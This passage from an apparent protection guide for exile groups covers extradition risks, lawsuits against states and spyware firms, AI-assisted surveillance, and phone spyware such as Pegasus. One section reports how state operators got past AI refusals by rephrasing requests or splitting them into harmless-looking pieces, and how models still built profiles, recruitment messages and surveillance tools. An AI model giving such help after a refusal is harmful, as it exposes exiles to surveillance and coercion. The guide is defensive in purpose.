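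China pursued Hasan for his work with Uyghur organisations, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it wanted his technical skills. His case matters to technologists because he was arrested on a Red Notice but held under the extradition treaty, so cancelling the notice did not free him. An engineer who checked only for a Red Notice would have missed the treaty, which was the greater danger.

Before any trip, the group should check every country on the route, including those where the traveller only changes planes. It should find out whether each country has an extradition treaty with the origin state in force or about to be, and whether local police arrest people on a Red Notice alone. Most notices are not public, but a traveller can ask the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files whether Interpol holds data on them. If the answer is no, it could still be out of date by the day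 of the flight. The traveller should carry the phone number of a lawyer in each country and agree a time to call a colleague after landing. When Hasan went silent for days after his arrest, his wife turned to a Uyghur organisation for help, but the family of an engineer with no public profile may not know whom to call.

States can also pursue exiles through channels outside Interpol. In December 2024 Lebanon arrested Abdulrahman Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian-Turkish poet, at Egypt's request. The United Arab Emirates then requested his transfer through the Arab Interior Ministers Council, a regional body, over a social media post criticising the Emirati government. Lebanon handed him over the next month, although he was not an Emirati citizen and had an appeal pending. CIVICUS Lens cites more than 20 such cases across seven Arab states between 2022 and 2026. An exile who has angered one member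 of such a body risks arrest and transfer when travelling to the others.

### What the host needs from the origin state

Laws and treaties protect exiles less if the host is afraid to offend the origin state. The 40 Uyghur men whom Thailand sent to China in February 2025 had spent over ten years in immigration detention. Other countries had offered to take them, UN officials had asked to see them, and the men had gone on hunger strike. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said that returning them helped avoid "retaliation from China", which is fairly clear evidence that the government was afraid. In the following months China pledged money for Thai agriculture, vehicle manufacturing and data industries, though the timing does not prove a bargain.

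Kenya had its own reasons for helping Uganda capture an opposition leader. In November 2024 the Ugandan politician Kizza Besigye disappeared in Nairobi, where he had gone for a book launch, and reappeared in Ugandan custody. Kenya's government denied involvement, but six months later its foreign minister admitted that Kenyan officers had assisted. Officials defended the operation by citing the national interest and trade with Uganda. Besigye, who is on trial for treason, was visiting Kenya rather than living there in exile, but Kenyan officers could help capture exiles in the same way.

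Such changes often come with some warning. Thailand had been negotiating an extradition treaty with Vietnam for about two years, and it signed an agreement on fighting crime and exchanging convicts in May 2025, six months before it deported Bdap. A group should follow treaty talks, loans, police agreements and state visits as closely as it follows threats. Britain suspended extradition to Hong Kong in 2020, but its government reopened the possibility in 2025 on a "case-by-case basis". Canada signed a memorandum with China in early 2026 that includes stronger police cooperation, according to Deibert. Each step is a good reason to repeat the assessment and ask a local lawyer what has changed, although neither means that the country will hand over a dissident, and courts in both countries could still refuse.

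An offshore reserve gives the origin state more to bargain over with the host, which may depend on that state for data-centre investment, chips or electricity that the reserve also needs. It would be sensible to choose a second country with different trading partners before the first becomes unsafe, and to keep people and a spare copy of the weights there.

### Whether the police can help

The best protection on record is very good. In October 2025, French police and the domestic intelligence service moved the founder of a Russian prisoners' rights group between safe houses until they had arrested the suspects in a possible plot to kill him. Belgian police warned the politician Darya Safai that someone might try to kidnap her after she criticised Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In Costa Rica, intelligence officials told a Nicaraguan journalist that his life was in danger and that he should move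 house and avoid public places. Their advice was accurate, but unlike the French officers, they left him to arrange his own protection and pay for it.

Police give close protection to very few people. Britain, France and Australia have set up websites that explain transnational repression and how to report it, which at least lets an exile prepare a report in the right form. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan argue that such sites need to come with visits to exile communities, trained officers and money for local groups. Britain has gone further than most, with police training, a parliamentary inquiry and a task force. Yet in December 2025 an attacker in Britain assaulted a former adviser to Imran Khan, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, outside the adviser's home, and men tried to force their way into another adviser's house. Roshaan Khattak, a Cambridge postgraduate who studies disappearances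 in Pakistan, has struggled to get the university or the police to act on threats against him.

The assessor should also ask which of the host government's employees can see an exile's address, since one of them could sell it even if the police are honest. In June 2026 a British court convicted a former Border Force officer and a retired Hong Kong policeman of spying on Hong Kong activists in Britain.

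A group can test the local police before an attack. It can ask to meet the officer responsible for transnational repression, report a minor incident, and note how long the reply takes and whether the police understood the threat. Deibert recommends that officers learn the politics and languages of the communities they serve, and points to the York Regional Police in Ontario as a model. If the local force has no named contact and dismisses a veiled threat against a relative as ordinary rudeness, the group should assume that it will have to handle everything short of an emergency itself, though police in another town in the same country might do better.

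### Suing the state that did it

Civil courts act much more slowly. Ghanem Al-Masarir, the Saudi satirist in London, sued Saudi Arabia in November 2019 over the hacking of his phones and the 2018 attack on him. Saudi Arabia claimed state immunity, the principle that one country's courts generally cannot try another country's government. British law makes exceptions, including for some personal injuries. In August 2022 a judge rejected the immunity claim and found that Saudi Arabia was probably responsible for both acts. Saudi Arabia won permission to appeal, but the appeal lapsed because it would not deposit security for Al-Masarir's costs. It then stopped taking part in the case.

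The final judgment came in January 2026, more than seven years after the hacking. Saini (2026), in *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, decided the case without a full trial because the absent defendant had offered nothing to suggest it could win. By then, Saudi Arabia had ignored orders to pay £150,000 and £180,000 towards Al-Masarir's legal costs, and the judge expected he would need to enforce the award of over £3 million in another country. Meanwhile, severe depression had ended his career, and he rarely left the house. The judgment has real value as a public finding of responsibility, but the money is too uncertain to include in a budget.

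The case depended on forensic evidence. Citizen Lab's *Saudi Arabia Ordered to Pay £3m to London Dissident Over Pegasus Spying* describes how its researchers traced the messages on the dissident's phone to a Saudi operator, and one of the researchers, Bill Marczak, testified. An exile who suspects spyware should therefore let an expert examine the phone before wiping or replacing it.

In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court made such claims easier to bring. Two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain, Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, say that Bahrain infected their computers with spyware called FinSpy, starting in 2011. The court held by three votes to two that Bahrain is not immune from their claim, as CMS's *State immunity and remote cyber operations* explains. Manipulating a computer in Britain can fall within the personal injury exception to state immunity even if the person doing it is abroad.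 The ruling lets the case go to trial but does not decide whether Bahrain infected the computers. It would probably not help a group that had lost only a copy of its model weights, because stealing a file does not injure anybody.

Other courts are less open to such claims. American judges have read their immunity law to require that the whole wrong take place in the United States, a condition that hacking from overseas does not meet. According to Lawfare, the European Court of Human Rights has held that a hack happens in the country where it originates. In an article summarised in Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026), the Citizen Lab researchers Siena Anstis and Marcus Michaelsen argue that immunity, territorial limits on courts and the diplomatic interests of host states make justice hard for victims to obtain, and that this exposes a deeper weakness in the refuge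 democracies offer. The British rulings are a narrow exception to their argument, because they help people who live in Britain, have good forensic evidence and can wait most of a decade.

### Suing and sanctioning spyware companies

A private company has less claim to immunity than a state, so some victims have sued the spyware maker instead. WhatsApp has had the most success. It sued NSO Group over the use of Pegasus spyware against about 1,400 of its users in 2019, and a jury awarded it $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut that sum to $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

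The ban has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 Meta said it had disrupted new attempts linked to NSO to trick users into opening malicious links, and asked the court to hold NSO in contempt (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*). Its evidence was a statement from one Meta investigator, who had found 23 new accounts with features that Meta associates with NSO's testing. Meta would not explain in detail how the investigator had found them, because that would help spyware makers hide. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. In October the judge ruled that Meta's evidence was not clear and convincing proof (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

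Individual victims have had less success in court. Journalists and other staff of El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in the United States in 2022 over at least 226 Pegasus infections. The trial court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and the trial court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute represents the journalists and plans to appeal.

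Governments can also sanction spyware firms without a victim having to go to court. In March 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned members of Intellexa, a consortium that sells spyware. The Commerce Department has put several firms on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them, and NSO was still on a US government blacklist in June 2026. A 2023 presidential order that bars federal agencies from using spyware with a record of abuse also appears to remain in force.

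Some of these penalties have since been lifted. The Commerce Department removed one company in October 2024 after it took steps against misuse of its technology. In December 2025 the Treasury dropped sanctions on some of the people it had linked to Intellexa, reportedly because they had shown they were separating themselves from it. Sanctions are meant to end when the target reforms, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the reform is genuine. Deibert adds that the US immigration service now has contracts with spyware firms, and he expects these contracts to help the firms sell to authoritarian governments. Sanctions are worth supporting as policy, but exiles cannot rely on them to keep their phones safe.

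### Who should be in charge of protection

Host governments disagree about whether to treat transnational repression mainly as a security problem or a human rights problem. In June 2025, the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, called it a threat to both and promised better monitoring and a shared plan for responding. In a November 2025 resolution focused on human rights defenders, the European Parliament urged EU states to coordinate data collection and use sanctions. Neither document is binding. EU human rights sanctions apply only to grave abuses such as killing and torture, so they don't cover most threats to exiles and their families.

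Deibert wants human rights to come first, partly because some victims felt that security officers treated them as sources. A civilian human rights office could run a hotline, explain what happened to each complaint and help people whom no intelligence officer would consider important. But it could not intercept a hired killer's messages or put a family in a safe house. The warnings in France, Belgium and Costa Rica came from police and intelligence officers, who had the powers and information needed to give them.

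Police and security services should lead when there is a threat of violence, and a civilian office should handle everything else and pass on urgent cases. Exiles who hold model weights should take a lawyer to any meeting with an intelligence service, since it may want the weights as much as it wants to protect their owners. But the American deportations expose a gap in both proposals, because the FBI was still investigating plots against exiles while immigration officers were deporting other exiles. The most useful question to ask whichever body a host puts in charge is whether it can stop a removal order, and how quickly.

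## Reducing what AI-assisted profiling can find

Even if a host country refuses to deport an exile, the origin state can still find them there. Before a state can threaten, recruit or attack someone, its officers usually have to collect material, match anonymous accounts to real people, look for weaknesses, locate the person and approach them. Skilled analysts used to do most of this by hand, but AI has made every stage cheaper. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that the cost of this manual work has protected people more than secrecy has.

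The fullest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes surveillance operations that used the American company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic found and disrupted them between January and July 2026.

| Operation | Scale | Who Anthropic thinks ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs in Syria | Over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels | Someone aligned with the Chinese government; low confidence that it was a contractor and not a state agency |
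| Religious groups across Asia | Thousands of investigations a month | A Chinese government-aligned intelligence operation; no confidence level given |
| Critics in China and abroad | Daily briefings; 10 private citizens named for "control" | People linked to city police and state security; no confidence level given |
| Foreign press and dissidents | 15 to 30 or more articles a day | A contractor for Chinese government clients; medium confidence |
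| Iranian opposition | 155,216 tweets, 39 accounts named | Two units tied to Iranian paramilitary and security agencies; high confidence |
| Mobile phone users in Mali | About 25 million SIM cards | Probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service |

Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such work is.

### Collecting and sorting

Ordinary software can copy posts in bulk, but until recently a person had to read them. In the Syria operation, the operator copied WhatsApp and Telegram messages with separate tools, then had Claude turn them into structured records in Chinese. One of the Iranian units analysed its 155,216 tweets to see who was connected to whom and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

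According to Anthropic, the Chinese religious affairs unit once needed many teams of analysts and now runs from a single office. Its targets ranged from Catholic cardinals and Tibetan exile leaders to private citizens. An "investigation" may be little more than a completed template, so the monthly number of investigations is better evidence of how many people the office can look at than of how much it learns about each. For an exile with no public profile, the number of people matters more, because an office that can open thousands of files a month has less reason to skip somebody unimportant.

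Profiling no longer depends on a few talented officers. A Chinese state security bureau turned its method into a staff manual, which includes a prompt for making Claude act as an intelligence analyst.

Mali's Lakana 360 platform applies similar methods to phone networks. A consultant used Claude to write much of the software, which collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national operators. It can recognise a speaker who has changed SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Its targets are inside Mali, but an exile who calls a relative there would presumably appear in its records too.

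### Matching accounts to people

The Iranian units built tools to link phone numbers and messaging accounts to names. One was a Firefox browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested people's identities from social networks. But a state may not need tools like these for deanonymisation, which means working out who is behind a pseudonymous account.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether a language model could name people from their posts alone. The test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess in 86 cases. Each attempt cost between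 $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

An origin state may well know an engineer's name and career from a former employer and want to find what the engineer writes under a pseudonym. To test this kind of search, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A language model summarised what each person had revealed. Software converted each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries had similar numbers, and selected the 100 accounts closest to each profile. One model chose the most likely of these, or none, and a stronger model compared that account with the profile and gave the match a confidence score. When the researchers accepted only high-scoring matches, they found 45 per cent of the accounts, and 99 per cent of the matches they accepted were correct.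 At the same accuracy, an older method that does not use language models found 0.1 per cent of the accounts.

Opening a new account offers limited protection against this. The researchers split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, discarded a year of comments in the middle, and treated the halves as separate accounts. They matched about a third of the pairs, with 99 per cent of their guesses correct. Each extra detail a user posts also adds to the risk. In another test, on film discussions, the researchers allowed 10 per cent of guesses to be wrong. They matched 3 per cent of users whose two sets of posts had one film in common, and 48 per cent of those with ten or more.

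Careful exiles should be harder to find than these figures suggest, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that somebody deliberately keeps apart. The most realistic test used partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. From 33 interviews that mentioned past research, the agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine correct, though they could not be certain. AI specialists who describe a past project in an anonymous interview may likewise give a model enough to find the published paper.

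### When the match is wrong

False matches matter as well, because a state may punish the wrong person. How many occur depends heavily on whom the state is searching for. Lermen and colleagues express the share of guesses that are correct, known as precision, with a formula:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Suppose a state has a list of suspects and a collection of anonymous accounts. π is the share of accounts that belong to someone on the list. T is the share of those accounts that the system names correctly, and F is the share it names wrongly. N is the share of the other accounts to which it attaches a suspect's name.

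With invented values of 50 per cent for T, 2 per cent for F and 1 per cent for N, about 94 per cent of the names will be right if half the accounts belong to suspects. But if the state searches 10,000 accounts and only 100 belong to suspects, the system will produce about 151 names, of which 50 will be right and the other two thirds will be people who had nothing to do with the accounts.

A careful operator can avoid most such errors by accepting fewer matches. The researchers calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9 per cent of those matches while getting nine out of ten guesses right. A security service may be less strict, since a wrong name does it little harm.

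### Looking for weaknesses

Once the state knows who someone is, it can look for ways to pressure them. The operator in the Syria case had Claude look for people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. The profiles also noted who had relatives in Xinjiang, information useful only to someone who can work with security agencies inside China. The religious affairs templates included a field for the target's *zhuashou*, or "grab handle", an official Chinese term for something to use against a person.

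States can also buy this kind of analysis. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform for a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. The operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for every answer. One of the six demographic groups was "diaspora". The operator had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the operator had used the later stages of S2T's surveillance methods against real people.

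Such profiling also puts people who are not exiles at risk. Another operator linked to Iran used Claude to add detail to an existing list of targets, and profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. A local colleague of an exile could end up on such a list through a staff page or a shared event.

### Finding a location

In Anthropic's tests, its best model located 6,000 social media photos with a median error of 37 kilometres, using only what was visible in the picture. It placed nearly a quarter of them within one kilometre. The strongest human players of a similar location-guessing game had a median error of 151 kilometres, although they worked from street scenes and could look around. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, had a median error of 385 kilometres but still placed one photo in six within a kilometre.

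Anthropic also asked six models to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of old posts, using web searches. The median error was between 20 and 31 kilometres, which is close enough to identify a city but not a home. At least one model reliably placed 135 users to within a kilometre. Of these, 95 had mentioned a street, a campus building or a particular venue, and 17 had revealed their location through less direct clues such as dialect, bus lines and local sports teams. The models probably located the other 23 by luck. Most of the users located to within a kilometre had therefore named a place, which people can learn to avoid.

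The operators Anthropic caught often looked for places where exiles would gather. The Chinese state security bureau asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, for venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, and for details of screenings organised by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. The religious affairs operators collected floor plans and structural diagrams of places of worship. Organisers tend to advertise many of these details themselves.

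### Making the approach

The Syria operation is the clearest example of AI helping an operator contact people. The main targets were Uyghurs who had joined Syria's new army, in units that China calls terrorist. The operator spoke no Arabic but tried to recruit people with access to the units by offering them money for information. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, checked whether the deception sounded right. Anthropic does not say whether anyone accepted. Armed fighters are not typical exiles, but the same method would work on a civilian group, and the same operator was monitoring Uyghur journalists abroad.

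Good grammar and the right dialect are therefore no longer signs that a stranger is genuine. A familiar writing style is not reliable evidence either. In a separate influence campaign, people whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and imitate him in live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an imitation. A state could do the same with an exile's public posts.

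### A Chinese campaign against critics abroad

Some operations try to wear exiles down without gaining their trust. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party at home and abroad. OpenAI banned the account.

The reports described more than 100 tactics. Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian, published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and provoked the activist Hui Bo into online arguments so that they could report his replies to X in bulk. They set up Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents, in case the dissidents themselves moved there. They once posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident that the person's public statements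 had broken the law. They also forged papers from a US county court to get a social media account removed, but did not complete the attempt.

One report claimed that 300 operators worked on such campaigns in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI could not confirm the numbers, and officials have reason to exaggerate in reports to their superiors. But its investigators found public traces of several operations, including the obituary, the copies of Hui's account and a website with the name the user had given. X had also restricted Hui's account, as the user claimed.

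A campaign can exhaust its target even if it reaches almost no other readers. The user's unit made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them received more than 300 shares or comments. According to the status reports, some dissidents still posted less or gave up, though Hui and another prominent target, the exile known as Teacher Li, were still active in late November 2025.

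The material OpenAI found online did not seem to come from its own models. The user said that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that run on an organisation's own computers. The user used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork, which let OpenAI see a campaign that would have existed without ChatGPT.

### What the models refused

AI companies train their models to decline harmful requests, and this stopped some of the work in the Syria operation. Claude declined several requests to help with covert interrogation and to create fake identities on a large scale, but it still helped with the profiling and the recruitment messages.

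Refusals were often easy to get around. Claude declined to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest in China, but once the user rephrased the request, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In another of the Chinese cases, it complied across many sessions. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped build many of their surveillance tools. It also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a different Iranian operator, who then made more progress by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces.

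Better training may not fix that last problem. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably block deanonymisation, because the method in their paper consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which ordinary users also do routinely.

Bans and refusals also have limits. Lakana 360 runs on local models inside Mali, so Anthropic's ban cut off the consultant's programming help but left the finished platform working. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the campaign went ahead anyway, and the user came back about two weeks later with a report on it. Refusals and bans slow an operator down and may expose the operation, but an exile group should still plan as though the state has a capable model that never refuses.

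### Giving a profiler less to work with

A group can start by testing what a model can find out about its members. With a member's consent, it can give an AI agent the member's public posts and ask who wrote them, where the person lives and which relatives they mention. At the prices in the deanonymisation study, this would cost a few dollars a person. If the group runs a model on its own computer, it doesn't have to send the answers to an outside company, though that model may be weaker than the state's. Finding nothing is only mildly reassuring, since the state may also hold passport files, phone records and stolen databases.

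People who post anonymously should use a different username for each account and discuss different subjects on each. The matching method in the study relied mainly on what people said, so a new email address helps little if the new account discusses the same employer, city and hobbies as the old one. Rewriting posts with AI can hide some personal details, but Lermen and colleagues cite research showing that revealing clues remain. Being careful about what to post does seem to help. In Anthropic's account-matching test, which used invented posts, Kimi K3 did about as well as the best models on easy and medium cases but fell behind when the evidence was noisier and the invented people were more careful.

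However, separation makes an anonymous author less convincing. An engineer who exposes a surveillance project has to show inside knowledge, which narrows the possible authors to a few people. It is often safer for an organisation to remove details that only one employee would know and publish the material under its own name.

Deleting old posts helps against anyone who starts collecting later, but does not remove copies that a state, a search engine or a web archive already has. With limited time, a member should begin with posts that reveal a home, a workplace, a regular routine or a relative, and leave old political opinions until last, because the state probably knows them already. Before deleting a conversation that contains threats, the member should save a private copy of them, since a lawyer may need it.

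Data brokers collect and sell personal records such as addresses and phone numbers. In many places a person can ask a broker to remove a record, and European data protection law gives residents a right to request erasure. These requests are worth making, particularly for home addresses, but a broker cannot recall records it has already sold, and another may list the same address the next month, so somebody has to repeat the requests every few months. A member who is about to move can get more out of the effort by keeping the new address off loyalty card accounts, delivery orders and public registers from the start.

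Other people can undo these precautions without meaning to, for example when a cousin posts a wedding photo, a church lists its volunteers on its website, or a friend tags everyone at a dinner. A single informant or hacked phone in a large chat can also expose everyone in it. One Iranian operator exported a private Telegram group with 244 members and built tools to map how they were connected. Using small chats for sensitive matters limits the damage. A group can also agree that members will ask before posting recognisable photos of each other, and will wait until an event is over before posting from it. It should take unnecessary names off its staff page, starting with the systems administrator's.

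Relatives are harder to bring into such an agreement, and not every clue they leave is useful. In the Twitter test, one user's tribute to a grandmother included her surname. Two models searched for family records and found the family's metropolitan area, but their guesses were almost 90 kilometres or more from the user's own home.

For events, organisers can announce the city and date early but send the address only to people who have registered, a day or even a few hours beforehand. They should never publish speakers' hotels or travel times. Sending the address late gives a distant analyst less time to study the building, but it does little against an informant who registers. It also reduces attendance, especially among newcomers, who may be the people the event is for. Organisers of a public march cannot withhold the route, because supporters need to know where to go and the authorities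 may require notice of it. They should assume that the origin state has the route and put their effort into protecting people along it.

Members need a way to check unexpected contact that does not depend on how convincing the message is. A member who hears from a supposed colleague can ring that colleague on a number the member already had. If a caller claims to be an immigration officer, the member can hang up and call the agency's published number, or ask a lawyer to do it. People forget these checks when a message is urgent or flattering, so a group should practise them.

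An engineer's former employer will still have a personnel file, but these precautions can keep the engineer's current address, friends and pseudonyms out of it.

### Whether the monitoring leads to attacks

Some of the dossiers may have been preparation for violence. A request for the meeting point of a march looks like planning of some kind, but the same information would help somebody who wanted to photograph the crowd, send hecklers or write a report for a superior. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), in which three Citizen Lab researchers analysed Anthropic's cases, notes that the company had not shown that the reconnaissance led to physical attacks. The Syria operator's campaign of mass complaints against Uyghur journalists is also not known to have gone beyond planning.

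OpenAI and Anthropic also cannot see what an officer does with a model's answer. They can read what the officer types, but only until they ban the account. The absence of a proven attack is therefore weak evidence that none took place. Stronger evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a trial in which prosecutors match a suspect's instructions to an AI-written dossier.

Anthropic says that nearly all the operators went after communities their governments had long targeted, so the cases don't show that states are pursuing new kinds of people. Tech Policy Press' *How AI is powering transnational repression* likewise says that AI did not create the practice. The cases do show that security agencies and their contractors already use AI to monitor exiles routinely, and that small teams can now do work that used to take many specialists. In a threat assessment, this is a good reason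 to stop assuming that the state will ignore an obscure member, but it doesn't justify raising everyone's estimated risk of assault.

### What AI companies could do

*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, an October commentary by Citizen Lab researchers (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), calls on AI companies to treat transnational repression as a threat of its own, separate from domestic surveillance and influence campaigns, and to act on notification, detection and the preservation of evidence. It bases this on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should address harm they are involved in. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI as of 8 November.

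Notification could help exiles most directly. Apple and Google already warn their own users about state-backed attacks, but the people in an AI-written dossier may never have used the AI company's model, and the company may have no way to contact them. The researchers suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats they understand. A general warning is less useful than a personal one, and communities may learn to ignore it if it comes too often. It would be better for companies to pass on specific details when they have them. The organisers of the Vancouver march would have benefited from knowing that a security bureau wanted their route, and a company could reach them through a trusted exile organisation without contacting every marcher.

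The researchers advise companies to look for suspicious combinations of tasks rather than rely on obvious words. A user who monitors social media, works out locations, guesses political views and lists personal weaknesses may be building a system for repression, even if each request looks innocent. Some human rights investigators do similar work, as would an exile group testing its own exposure, so a person should review such cases before the company closes an account. Operators can spread the tasks over several accounts and companies, which makes it important for companies to share what they find. Operators can also move to local models, which no company monitors.

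Preserving evidence may matter most to victims who hope to go to court. Experts can examine a hacked phone, as they did for Al-Masarir, but a dossier leaves no trace on the victim's device. The best record of it may be the banned user's conversations on the AI company's servers. If the company deletes them on its normal schedule, the victim may never prove who requested the dossier. If it keeps them, it holds a collection of addresses, relatives and weaknesses that a hostile state would like to steal. A sensible compromise would be for the company to encrypt the records of confirmed cases, let very few employees open them, and keep them long enough for a court to request them, which can take years.

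## Protecting phones against spyware

AI profiling relies mostly on what exiles and their friends reveal. To read private messages or listen in on a meeting, a state usually needs to hack a phone or computer. Many states do this with commercial products known as mercenary spyware, such as NSO Group's Pegasus. Rival products include Predator, from the Intellexa consortium, and spyware from Candiru, which, like NSO Group, was founded in Israel.

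### How spyware takes over a phone

A phone constantly handles data from strangers, including messages, pictures and web pages. The software that does this contains mistakes, and a few of them let a specially built message or page run an attacker's instructions. Phone makers isolate each app from the rest of the device, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to get into an app and others to reach the rest of the device. Engineers call this series an exploit chain. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the maker has a fix.

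Some attacks work only if the target taps a link. In summer 2025, a human rights lawyer from Balochistan, Pakistan, received such a link over WhatsApp from an unknown number, and Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) attributes the attack to Predator spyware. A zero-click attack needs no action by the target, because the phone processes the harmful data automatically. Someone holding the phone, such as a border officer, can also install spyware directly.

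Spyware with full control of a phone can copy messages, emails, photos and passwords, track the phone's location, and turn on the microphone and camera. Encrypted messaging does not prevent this. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp scramble a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it, which stops the phone company and anyone tapping the network from reading it. But the phone has to unscramble the message to display it, and the spyware can read it then. Disappearing messages reduce the number of old messages an attacker finds, but the spyware can still read new ones as they arrive.

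Encryption is still worth using because it forces a state to attack phones one by one. Without it, the state could collect everyone's messages from the network, as Mali's monitoring platform does with ordinary calls and texts.

An infected phone exposes both sides of every conversation, so spyware on a friend's phone can reveal a careful exile's secrets. This probably happened to Jamal Khashoggi.

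### The Khashoggi case

Khashoggi was a Saudi journalist who moved to the United States in 2017 and criticised the Saudi government in the Washington Post. One of his allies was Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident with a large online following who had received asylum in Canada in 2014. They exchanged hundreds of WhatsApp messages, which Abdulaziz later showed to CNN. The two men were planning a volunteer force to challenge pro-government accounts on Twitter, and Khashoggi had promised $30,000 for it. Khashoggi was also much ruder about the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, in private than in his columns.

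In June 2018, shortly after ordering something online, Abdulaziz received a text message about a parcel delivery and tapped the link. Citizen Lab's *The Kingdom Came to Canada* (2018) concludes with high confidence that his phone was infected with Pegasus, and links the operator to Saudi Arabia. The researchers had already noticed signs of an infected device in Quebec that moved between a home connection and a university network. This pattern matched Abdulaziz's routine, and he still had the text message. The researchers thought it less plausible that the signals came from somebody else's phone.

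Saudi authorities arrested Abdulaziz's brothers and friends shortly after the infection, according to CHAT News Today, a Canadian news outlet. In August Abdulaziz told Khashoggi he had heard the government knew about their plan. "God help us," Khashoggi replied. Citizen Lab published its findings on 1 October. The next day Khashoggi walked into the Saudi consulate in Istanbul, where Saudi agents killed him.

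Investigators later found traces of Pegasus on the phones of two women close to him.

| Person | Relationship to Khashoggi | What investigators found | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar Abdulaziz | Political ally | Infection, with high confidence | From June 2018, before the killing |
| Hanan Elatr | Married him in June 2018 | An attempt to install Pegasus while Emirati officers held her phone; nobody has confirmed that it worked | April 2018, before the killing |
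| Hatice Cengiz | Engaged to him when he died | Infection | Days after the killing |

The operators could have learned from Abdulaziz's phone what Khashoggi thought of the crown prince, what the two men were planning and how much money Khashoggi had promised. If the attempt on Elatr's phone worked, they could also have followed the couple's travel and meetings. Cengiz's phone could have shown what she was telling Turkish investigators and journalists, but it could not have helped anyone plan the killing.

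None of this proves that spyware led to Khashoggi's death. Nobody has published a forensic examination of his own phones. The killers did not need spyware to know when he would arrive. He had visited the consulate on 28 September to get papers for his marriage to Cengiz, and staff had told him to return on 2 October. In 2021 the US government published an intelligence assessment that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi, but the assessment did not mention spyware. NSO denies that its technology had anything to do with the murder.

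Abdulaziz believes that the hacking played a major part in Khashoggi's death. He may well be right about the motive, since his messages would have revealed that Khashoggi, a well-known columnist, was also funding an organised opposition. But Saudi officials had other reasons to resent Khashoggi and other ways of getting information about him. The evidence shows that a Saudi-linked operator could read Khashoggi's messages with Abdulaziz in the months before his death, but not who read them or what they decided as a result.

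An exile group needs much the same precautions whatever the motive was. A hacked phone in Quebec exposed the plans of a man in another country, so the group should protect the phones of everyone who regularly talks to its most threatened members, including contacts who are little known.

### Carine Kanimba

Spyware can also help a state that already has its target in prison. Paul Rusesabagina, whose story inspired the film *Hotel Rwanda*, became a critic of Rwanda's government while living abroad. In August 2020 he boarded a plane in Dubai that he thought was going to Burundi, but it took him to Rwanda, where the authorities jailed him. His daughter Carine Kanimba, a citizen of Belgium and the United States, campaigned for his release.

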